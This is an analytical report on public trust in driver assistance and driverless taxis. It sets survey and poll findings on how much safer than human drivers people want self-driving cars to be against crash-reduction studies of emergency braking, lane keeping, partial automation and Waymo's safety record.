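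People can want to keep control of a car and still want a high level of automation. In a 2016 survey by the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book, the most popular choice was a Level 4 car that the driver could still steer, according to Fortune (2016). Some people who reject driverless cars may therefore object mainly to the missing steering wheel. A wheel might not make them safer, though, because distracted drivers can take a long time to regain control.

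### More automation for other people

People also prefer assistance to full automation because they are confident in their own driving. In *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) asked half of a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans what level of automation they preferred for themselves, and the other half what they preferred for other people. *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the research, reports averages of Level 2 for themselves and Level 3 for others. In a second experiment with 803 people, preference for riding in fully automated cars averaged 40 out of 100 for themselves and 52 for others.

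The two groups in the second experiment thought equally well of the cars but differed in how they rated the human who would otherwise be driving. About 77% of participants considered themselves better drivers than an automated vehicle. Operators of the simulated pasteurization plant also compared themselves with the automation. Even if driverless cars improved every year, people who overrate their own driving could continue to think they drive better.

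Agarwal and colleagues call these self-assessments biased, and as a group they must be to some extent, since most people can't drive better than most others. But any particular person may still be right. A careful 50-year-old driver with a clean record may well drive better than many of the automated cars they have heard about. People also have selfish reasons to want automation for others, because other people's driving can kill them and they give up nothing when someone else's car is automated.

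Drivers' overconfidence explains only part of the reluctance. When participants answered for other people, their own skill no longer mattered, yet the average rose only from 40 to 52 out of 100. Even if no driver were overconfident, the public would therefore probably still be lukewarm about full automation.

### A step or a stopping place?

The most direct evidence on whether people move on from driver assistance comes from 316 drivers who happened to answer the AAA Foundation's survey twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Zhang and colleagues give percentages for every move between levels, so the numbers of people can be calculated.

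| Level they would be most comfortable owning | 2019 or 2020 | 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No automation or Level 1 | 63 | 71 |
| Level 2 | 76 | 100 |
| Level 3 | 70 | 65 |
| Level 4 or 5 | 107 | 80 |

Of the 60 drivers who switched to Level 2, most (41) had previously chosen a higher level of automation, and 19 had chosen a lower one. Of the 76 who had chosen Level 2 the first time, 40 chose it again, 15 moved to a lower level, 13 moved up to Level 3, and only eight moved up to Level 4 or 5.

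In all, 54 people moved down from the driverless levels, 4 and 5, while 27 moved up to them. If moves in either direction had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 200 times. Some people probably answered carelessly, and those who start at the top of a scale can only move down. But if overall opinion had stayed the same, careless answers alone would have moved about as many people up to the driverless levels as down from them. The 316 people are not a representative sample, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

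Many Americans seem to want driver assistance but nothing more automated in the cars they own, and some of them used to want more. However, the survey question was about ownership, and nearly all driverless cars are taxis. Someone could prefer Level 2 in their own car and still take a Waymo home from a bar. Drivers may also favour what they can already buy. Level 2 gained support while it was becoming common in new cars, and in 2025 no dealer could sell them a Level 4 car.

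## Does trust follow the measured safety record?

Trust in driving automation follows measured safety only loosely. Emergency braking prevents about half of the rear-end crashes a car would otherwise cause. Lane keeping prevents far fewer crashes, yet in 2016 its owners trusted it more than owners of emergency braking trusted theirs. Trust in partial automation has risen even though researchers have found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but more Americans expect driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries than to reduce them.

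### Emergency braking and lane keeping

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), the largest American study of these features, links equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. It was produced by PARTS, the partnership between carmakers and the government. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal ones. The feature has also improved, with the overall reduction rising from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

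The method needs no mileage figures. It uses the number of times other drivers ran into the back of a car as a measure of how much that car was on the road, because the car's own emergency braking should make little difference to those crashes. If S is the number of times a group of cars hit the vehicle in front and C is the number of times another vehicle hit them from behind, then

reduction = 1 − (S/C for cars with the feature) ÷ (S/C for cars without it).

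For example, if cars without the feature hit someone 100 times for every 100 times someone hits them, and cars with it hit someone 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49%.

The 49% estimate could be too high, because a car that brakes hard by itself may surprise the driver behind. If that made other drivers hit these cars 10% more often, the true reduction would be 44%. A large error is unlikely, since PARTS cites comparisons using actual mileage that support the method. The study also had no data on whether the feature was on during a crash, but this matters little for emergency braking because nearly all drivers leave it on.

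The effect on insurance claims is smaller. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with emergency braking alone. The two figures are compatible because these claims cover all the damage a driver does to other people's property, including damage from sideswipes and parking knocks that emergency braking can't prevent.

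Lane features have prevented far fewer crashes. PARTS found no significant reduction in crashes where a single car left the road for cars that only warn the driver. Cars that also steer back towards the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes.

If trust depended mainly on crash records, people should trust emergency braking much more than lane keeping. The table shows the crash reductions alongside the AAA surveys and IIHS dealership checks.

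| | Emergency braking | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the crashes it is meant to prevent | 49% | 5% |
| Owners who trusted it, 2016 | 71% | 84% |
| Drivers who want it in their next car, 2025 | 64% | 59% |
| Cars with it switched on, 2016 | 93% | 51% |
| Cars with it switched on, 2024 | 94% | 87% |

Owners trusted the less effective feature more. The visible-competence hypothesis predicts this, because a driver can feel lane keeping at work on every trip but may own a car for years before it brakes in an emergency. But this isn't strong evidence for the hypothesis, because the owners were judging early systems, AAA's question combined lane keeping with lane-departure warnings, and some people may have taken "trust" to mean that a feature does its job rather than that it prevents many crashes.

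Emergency braking does better in the other rows, but probably not because of its crash record. The dealership checks suggested that whether drivers leave a feature on depends largely on how annoying it is. Many more drivers now leave their lane systems on, although PARTS found no significant change over time in how many crashes those systems prevented.

### Partial automation

Level 2 systems are harder to reconcile with the idea that trust follows safety, because they look impressive but their safety benefit is doubtful. HLDI did report early evidence in a bulletin that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but called for more research into how.

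Later studies had different results. In 2021 HLDI compared claims for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues. Property damage claims were 8% lower for cars with collision warning and emergency braking, but neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist lowered them further, according to IIHS. BMW's Driving Assistant Plus had no significant extra benefit either.

BMWs with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer property damage claims, while those with only collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer. But the cars with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. That system may explain the whole difference.

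Claims data could easily miss a real benefit from partial automation. Drivers use these systems mainly on motorways and similar roads, where few crashes happen. American interstates carried 26% of miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. A system that prevented a fifth of all interstate crashes would therefore reduce a car's total crashes by only 2%.

In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) addressed this by using police reports from 17 states and analyzing fast roads without junctions separately. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that partial automation might prevent. At first, the Nissan system seemed to reduce these crashes.

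| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Rear-end crash rate compared with cars that had none of it |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| The same, plus ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

The increase from 54% to 62% means that cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with everything except lane centring. Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. The apparent benefit was just as large there. The system is mostly off on those roads, so it can't be preventing those crashes, and something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible.

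Headlights are one possible explanation for the differences in crash rates. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, and the differences were greatest in the dark. For BMW, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on either kind of road.

Research on General Motors' Super Cruise comes close to separating how well a car seems to drive from how safe it is. Cicchino describes a study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than with the driver in control under similar conditions, a difference a passenger would notice. But a comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk on highways. The system may still prevent some crashes, since the comparison could have missed a small effect and looked at whether cars had the system, not whether it was on.

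The Nissans and BMWs were five to eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may be better. PARTS's data include cars up to model year 2023, but lane centring made little difference there either. Cars with lane warnings, lane keeping and lane centring had 4.4% fewer crashes in which they ran off the road, while cars with only the first two had 5.3% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 10.6% with lane centring and 9.2% without it. These figures cover all roads, so a modest benefit on motorways might not show up in them either.

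In the AAA Foundation's survey, trust in a Level 2 (partially automated) car to avoid a crash rose between 2019 and 2025, although researchers found no clear safety benefit during that period. Many drivers see partial automation differently from David Harkey, the president of IIHS, who called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

This supports the idea that trust can grow without a safety record behind it, but there is another explanation. Cars with Level 2 systems usually have emergency braking too. Someone who says a Level 2 car will avoid crashes may be thinking of the whole car, which probably does crash less than an older one. To rule this out, a survey would have to ask about two cars with the same emergency braking, only one of which has lane centring.

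### Tesla's crash figures and the type of road

Tesla publishes crash rates for its cars with Autopilot on and with only active safety features on, and presents Autopilot as improving safety. Owners convinced by those figures are in a sense trusting a safety record, but the comparison is misleading unless it accounts for where people use Autopilot.

The interstate figures show how large the problem is. If 26% of miles and 10% of crashes are on interstates, the crash rate per mile there, relative to the rate on all other roads, is

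(10 ÷ 26) ÷ (90 ÷ 74) ≈ 0.32.

If a driver used a system on every interstate mile and nowhere else, and it had no effect on crashes, the driver would still have 68% fewer crashes per mile with it on than with it off. The difference would come from the roads, since interstates have fewer crashes per mile. A company could publish both rates accurately and still make a useless system appear to prevent about two-thirds of crashes.

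In practice, people also drive by hand on motorways and use Autopilot on ordinary roads. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller gap between the crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. Drivers may also take over in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, and those harder miles then raise the crash rate for manual driving.

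### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* covered the company's release of the figures in September. By Waymo's count, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with a reported injury (82% fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

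It is easy to work back from these figures to the number of crashes. Waymo's unrounded reduction is 82.12%, so

expected crashes = 841 ÷ 0.8212 ≈ 1,024, and observed crashes = 1,024 − 841 = 183.

Over 271.3 million miles, the rate is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo. Random variation in Waymo's count of 183 injury crashes is about 27 either way, so luck can't explain the gap. If Waymo's comparison is wrong, the error must be in the human figure, which would have to be more than five times the true rate for the two to be equal.

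The human figure is partly an estimate. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the police-reported rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74%, but that comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury.

Waymo also counts crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle involved. This comparison needs no estimate of unreported injuries and also gives a reduction of 82%.

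Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. In most of these the Waymo was probably the car in front, and better driving can only partly prevent another driver from running into it.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers on similar roads would have only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. Waymo does report crashes that caused a death or serious injury. Its cars had about three of these, while human drivers would have had 58.

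### The insurers' own check

Waymo chose the methods behind its figures, so a study from an organisation funded by car insurers is a useful check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

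The three researchers had to decide which of Waymo's crashes to count, because companies reported even trivial contact to the federal regulator and ordinary drivers don't. They read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree.

This judgement greatly affects the result. Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes on public roads, the researchers marked 25 as reportable and 39 as possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Counting only the 25 would give 0.5 crashes per million miles, 88% below the human rate, so including the doubtful cases made the comparison less favourable to Waymo. Counting all 372 would give 7.4, well above the human rate, but that would compare all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the more serious crashes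 of human drivers.

Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. But Waymo had only two crashes there in about 560,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance, so the result means almost nothing. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own figures it had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

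The two organisations disagree about how often human drivers crash in San Francisco. The last column below shows the human injury rates from Teoh and colleagues, increased by Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to make them comparable with Waymo's benchmark. All rates are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, by Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, from the IIHS study |
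|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The two human rates are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times IIHS's. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, which tend to have busy streets and many crashes. Some adjustment is fair, but this one is very large and depends on a statistical model. Using IIHS's human rates in all four cities would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about two-thirds, which is not enough to change the conclusion.

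Driverless taxis also have an advantage in injury statistics because they often drive empty. In nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, the taxi was empty. If those crashes had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied taxis did, about 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury, instead of 21. Raising Waymo's 2026 injury rate in the same proportion gives 0.93 per million miles, still 75% below the company's benchmark for human drivers.

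The comparison is with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", and that it's also legitimate to compare the car with how well a human could drive. The results apply only to Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate their crash rates without it.

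### What Americans expect driverless cars to do to road safety

YouGov asked Americans in March 2025 whether widespread use of driverless cars would raise or lower the number of people killed or injured in traffic accidents. It repeated the question in September 2025 and May 2026.

| Effect on people killed or injured | March 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 34% | 42% | 34% |
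| Decrease | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| No difference | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Not sure | 31% | 28% | 29% |

Given YouGov's margins of error, a change in the top row must exceed about 5.3 points to be statistically significant, and both the 8-point rise and the 8-point fall do. The share expecting a decrease rose by 5 points between September and May, slightly more than chance would explain, but its 3-point rise since March 2025 could easily be due to chance. Over the whole 14 months, opinion got worse and then recovered, with no clear overall change.

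Waymo's safety record barely changed. Waymo's earlier update reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the same figure from the company after 220 million. A cumulative figure can hide a few bad months because the older miles dilute the new ones. But for the reduction to remain at 82% after 271 million miles, it must have been roughly 80% to 85% over the last 51 million. The improvement in opinion by May 2026 therefore can't have been a response to a sudden improvement in the cars.

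Answers to other questions were even further from Waymo's record. In all three polls, only 6% or 7% thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than one driven by an average person. In May 2026, 61% thought a pedestrian at a crossing was safer if the approaching car had an average human driver, and 11% thought the pedestrian was safer if it was driverless. Waymo reports that its taxis had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 93.

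Answers about road safety changed more. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the share who thought driverless cars would be good for road safety rose from 19% to 28%, and the share who thought they would be bad for it fell from 39% to 32%. Slightly more people still thought the effect would be bad than good.

### Why people might not follow the figures

Many people have probably never seen the figures. In May 2026, 40% of Americans weren't sure whether driverless taxis operated in their own state, and someone who doesn't know that is unlikely to know the taxis' injury rate. But ignorance alone doesn't explain why guesses leaned towards the pessimistic answer, "increase", by 34% to 21%. People who knew nothing could have chosen "not sure", as 29% did, and the rest might have split evenly.

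Others may know the figures and doubt them. Waymo sells the rides, selects the human benchmark and is the only source for its own mileage. But several parts of the record don't depend on its word. Federal rules require it to report crashes, the regulator can investigate gaps in the reports, and IIHS did its own analysis. Waymo would also have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold, reporting 271 million miles after driving about 48 million, for its true injury rate to match its human benchmark. YouGov's last poll was in May, two months before the IIHS study came out, so the series can't show whether independent confirmation increases trust.

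YouGov's question is also about driverless cars in general once they are widespread, rather than Waymo specifically. A well-informed person could accept that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers and still expect worse from companies that publish less data. They might also expect more traffic, which Teoh and colleagues say could reduce or even reverse the benefit. The traffic worry is weak, because at the crash rates in the IIHS study, traffic would have to more than triple before total crashes matched today's.

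Some people compare the car with their own driving. When asked whether a driverless car or "a car driven by you" was safer to ride in, 72% chose their own driving and 8% chose the driverless car. Someone who believes they drive much better than average can accept that the car is safer than the average driver and still think they are safer than the car. But by Waymo's benchmark, a driver would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. Some careful drivers may achieve that, but surely not 72% of all drivers.

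Whatever the reason, the mismatch is good evidence that a strong safety record doesn't produce trust by itself, but much weaker evidence that people judge by how competent the car looks. Few people in the May 2026 poll had ever ridden in a driverless car, and only 19% said driverless taxis were available in their town. Most of the rest have had little chance to watch one drive, so their opinions probably come from the news, other people and their general view of machines. The visible-competence hypothesis fits owners of Level 2 cars better, because they see the system work every day.

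An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to groups and ask everyone YouGov's question. Before answering, one group would see no information, a second would see Waymo's injury figures attributed to Waymo, and a third would see the same reduction attributed to IIHS. If people don't know the record, both versions should change their answers, but if they distrust the company, only the IIHS version should. A fourth group could watch a video of a smooth ride with no figures, to test whether seeing the car drive well persuades people more than statistics do.

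Such an experiment would need about 510 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 26% in the share who expect more deaths and injuries. The researchers should also ask again a few weeks later, because people may accept a number when they see it and then return to their old view.

AAA's 2020 survey can't replace such an experiment. About as many people said that rigorous tests would make them feel safer as said that a demonstration would, and people are often wrong about what would change their minds.

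## How much safer than people must a self-driving car be before people accept it?

In surveys, people usually want a self-driving car to be several times as safe as a human driver. Chinese and South Korean respondents implicitly required a car about four to five times as safe, or 75% to 80% fewer deaths. But many Americans say they would refuse even a perfectly safe driverless taxi, so acceptance must depend on more than safety.

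### Why people accept some risks more readily than others

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used the risks people already run to infer how much risk they will accept. He estimated that they accept about a thousand times as much risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, as from things they have no choice about. His method assumes that society has already found roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies, as Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. On that assumption, a new technology is acceptable if it is no riskier than an old one with similar benefits, so a self-driving car would only have to be as safe as a human driver.

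In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept, and got a stricter answer. People were less willing to accept risks that were new or outside their control, and they wanted ordinary driving to be much safer than it was. According to Liu and colleagues, this study and a later one suggest that the risk from motor vehicles would have to be five to eight times lower before the public found it acceptable.

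People driving their own cars and passengers in driverless taxis both choose to take a risk, but only the drivers have some control over it. This could explain why people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than their own driving. It doesn't explain why they would prefer a human taxi driver to an equally safe machine, because a passenger has no control in either case.

### How safe people think they are

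In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to test whether people demand very safe self-driving cars because they think so highly of their own driving.

In the first study, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative sample used a slider to estimate what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. On another slider, half of them indicated how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would accept a ride, from 0% (as many accidents) to 100% (no accidents). The other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver.

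The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The safer people thought their own driving was, the safer they wanted the car to be. According to Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, people who thought they were just 10% safer than average were satisfied with a car that was 10% safer, while those who thought they were 70% to 95% safer wanted one that eliminated around 90% of accidents.

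A few bad drivers can raise the average accident rate well above most drivers' own rate, so the 66% doesn't prove that most people overrate themselves. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drivers caused 73% of all accidents. If the other 80 shared the remaining 27% equally, each would have about a third of the average accident rate and could truthfully say that accidents would fall by 66% if everyone drove as they do.

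The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 Americans to rank themselves against other drivers. Half claimed to be safer than at least 76% of drivers, so many of them must be wrong. This is the better-than-average effect, most people's belief that they are more skilled than average. One in twenty gave themselves the top score, which Bonnefon describes as reserved for the best driver in the United States.

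The exact levels of safety people demanded in this second study are less reliable because the question mixed two scales. Its introduction described a car as "10% safer" if it lowered the chance of dying, but participants then used a slider to choose the percentage of drivers the car would have to be safer than. An answer of 10% could therefore mean a car slightly safer than the average driver or one less safe than nearly all drivers.

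In both studies, people generally demanded more of the self-driving car than of the human driver. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a human who does no better. A few enthusiasts demanded less of the car. In the second study, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, but only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

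### Does a more modest self-image lower the demand?

The second study gives some evidence that self-image is not the main obstacle to self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues estimated how likely people were to accept a driver at a given level of safety, comparing those who rated themselves above that level with those who did not. The table converts their results into odds ratios. Odds are the number who accept divided by the number who refuse, and a ratio of 1 would mean that self-image made no difference.

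| Safety level of the driver | Odds ratio, self-driving car | Odds ratio, human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than 50% of drivers | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Safer than 75% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Safer than 90% | 0.58 | 0.14 |

If 60% of the more modest group would accept the driver, a ratio of 0.58 means that 46% of the more confident group would too, and a ratio of 0.14 means that only 17% would. Self-image was linked much more closely to what people demanded of human drivers than to what they demanded of self-driving cars. The first study did not show the same difference, so this result would be weak evidence on its own.

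The third study tested directly whether people demand safer self-driving cars because they overrate themselves. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, citing driving as one example. Those participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars were almost the same as the others', and the small difference could have been chance.

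This suggests that making drivers more humble about their skill would do little to increase acceptance of driverless taxis. But participants still considered themselves better than average after the correction, and a stronger correction might have had more effect. They also answered on 22 May 2018, two months after the fatal Uber crash, when Americans were unusually wary of self-driving cars.

### Four to five times as safe

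People find it hard to name a percentage on a slider because few have thought about the question. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used a less direct method with 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated it with 549 people in South Korea.

Each participant considered only one kind of car, human-driven or self-driving. They said whether they could accept various risks from it, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Fewer people accepted the more frequent risks, and the share who accepted them closely followed a formula of the form

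share accepting = a − b × log(frequency of the risk),

where a and b are numbers fitted to the answers. The researchers then found the frequency that a given share of people would accept from each kind of car, and divided one by the other. For example, half of the South Koreans would accept 1.0 death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars but only 0.22 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. The next table averages these ratios over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%.

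| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Waymo's taxis may already be as safe as respondents demanded in terms of injuries. The company reports that they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe on that measure. The comparison is rough because it applies the taxis' American record to the demands of respondents from outside the United States.

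The ratios compare two limits that people stated, and neither limit resembles the risk they live with.

| Road deaths a year per 100,000 people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept this from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Half would accept this from human-driven cars | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Actual rate | 8.5 | 18.8 |

Taken literally, the answers imply that half of the Chinese respondents would not accept human driving unless it became about 90 times as safe. They would want self-driving cars to cause 376 times fewer deaths than traffic in China actually does. Yet people there travel by car every day, so stated limits are poor evidence of when people will start to use something. The four-to-fivefold ratio between the two demands may still be meaningful if people exaggerate both by about the same factor.

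Liu and colleagues also tested why people want more than equal safety. They asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine taking a taxi that was as safe as human drivers are on average. Some read that a person was driving, and others that the car drove itself. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the self-driving taxi, which the researchers attributed to lower trust in its driving rather than greater fear of the taxi.

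Most of these students (207) had no driving experience, so pride in their own driving can hardly be the reason. More likely, some didn't fully believe that the two taxis were equally safe. An average also leaves out the kinds of mistakes a driver makes, and a student might worry that the car would make a mistake no person would make.

### The case for not waiting

If regulators waited until self-driving cars met demands like these, people might die in crashes that the cars could have prevented. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a 2017 model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, with 500 scenarios for when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve. Kalra and Groves compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

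Introducing self-driving cars sooner could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Earlier introduction saved more lives than later introduction in nearly all of the short-term scenarios and all of the long-term ones.

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. Cars that were 10% safer and did a fifth of all driving would save 37,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 740 lives a year, while cars that were 90% safer and did half of all driving would save 37,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 16,650. By this rough calculation, most of the benefit of early release comes from getting the much safer cars sooner, which is supposed to happen because companies learn from every mile their cars drive.

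Both steps depend on people riding in the cars. If only the 11% who would accept a slightly safer car used one, and they did 11% of all driving, the first figure would fall from 740 lives saved a year to about 400. The companies would also have fewer miles to learn from.

Early crashes could also turn the public against the cars. Shariff and colleagues warn that this reluctance might be very hard to overcome later. Suppose that early release has a probability q of causing a backlash that delays widespread use by d years, and that waiting w years would avoid any backlash. Waiting then brings widespread use sooner, on average, only if

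q × d > w.

If the choice is between waiting five years and releasing the cars now with an even chance of a backlash, waiting is better only if the backlash would last more than ten years. This rough comparison is biased towards waiting because it assumes that the cars would improve just as fast without carrying passengers. However, it also leaves out the people whom the early cars would kill, which is a reason to wait.

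Bonnefon raises two further difficulties. The first is that safer cars could still lead to more deaths if people travelled more. If human drivers kill seven people in a billion miles and self-driving cars would kill five, deaths would rise to ten if people travelled twice as far because the journey had become so pleasant. The second is that self-driving cars would save some people but kill others who might have survived if they had been driving themselves. He still thinks it right to use the cars to save lives.

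By Waymo's own count, its taxis already have over 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the company no longer faces a choice like the one Kalra and Groves modelled. The argument for early release now matters mainly for companies with weaker records.

### What official standards require

Survey respondents demand more safety than official standards require. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that self-driving cars should be released only if they are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Shariff and colleagues point out that how much safer they must be remains an open question.

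Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes drunk driving, but the Act gives no figure for how much higher. The wording resembles the test British courts already use for careless driving, which is whether someone drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

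A standard of that kind can apply to a single manoeuvre as well as to a crash rate. Waymo's taxis have driven past stopped school buses while children were getting off, as Hawkins (2026) mentions in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*. A careful driver doesn't do that, so the taxis fail the standard on that manoeuvre even if they have few crashes overall.

Proving that a car meets a safety standard takes far more driving for deaths than for injuries. If human drivers would have E fatal crashes over some distance, self-driving cars with 10% fewer would have 0.9 × E. To rule out chance at the usual 95% confidence level, the gap of 0.1 × E must exceed about 1.96 × √(0.9 × E), so E must be at least 346. At the American rate of 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, that requires about 32 billion miles, more than 100 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.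 For injury crashes, at Waymo's benchmark of 3.8 per million miles, it requires about 92 million miles.

A regulator who insisted on proof that self-driving cars cause slightly fewer deaths than human drivers could never approve the first ones, because collecting that evidence would require the cars to be in wide use already.

### Would people ride in a perfectly safe car?

Survey respondents who use a slider to show how safe a self-driving car must be don't have to act on their answer, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could differ substantially from their results. People booking a taxi see a price and a waiting time, but no figure comparing the car's safety with a human driver's. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) report in *Regulating Robotaxis* that the leading driverless taxi company was providing over 400,000 trips a week by the spring of 2026.

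But Waymo can fill its taxis from a willing minority, so busy taxis don't refute the surveys. Even if a different person took each of the 400,000 trips, the riders would be only about 0.15% of American adults, far fewer than the 11% in the first slider study who would accept a car barely safer than the average driver.

The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, surveyed 2,081 American consumers in March 2026. Hawkins reports that 53% would not ride in a driverless taxi, 26% weren't currently considering it, and 5% would use one right now. When told to assume the technology was "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never consider it and 22% weren't currently considering it. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* makes the public sound more hostile than this by reporting that the people who weren't currently considering a ride never would.

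Perfect safety reduced outright refusal by only 11 points, and part of that drop may be due to slightly different wording in the two questions. The group also asked people to choose between a perfectly safe driverless taxi and one with a human driver.

| Choice offered | Driverless taxi | Human driver | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi is perfectly safe | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Driverless taxi is perfectly safe and $5 cheaper | 19% | 48% | 33% |

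A $5 discount raised the driverless taxi's share by seven percentage points, but one in three people said no amount of money would get them to ride in one.

These answers make the earlier safety demands harder to interpret. The slider in the first of Shariff and colleagues' studies ended at a car that eliminates all accidents, and it had no position for "I wouldn't ride in one at all". People who objected for other reasons would probably have moved it to the far end, so some of the apparent demand for perfect safety may be a rejection of self-driving cars altogether.

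The poll may still overstate how many people reject driverless taxis for reasons other than safety. At least a third of respondents don't use taxis or ride-hailing at all, so they may have refused a driverless taxi without having anything against it. Others may not have believed that the taxi would be "100 percent safe". The Chinese students trusted the self-driving taxi less even after reading that it was as safe as a human driver, which is easier to believe than perfect safety.

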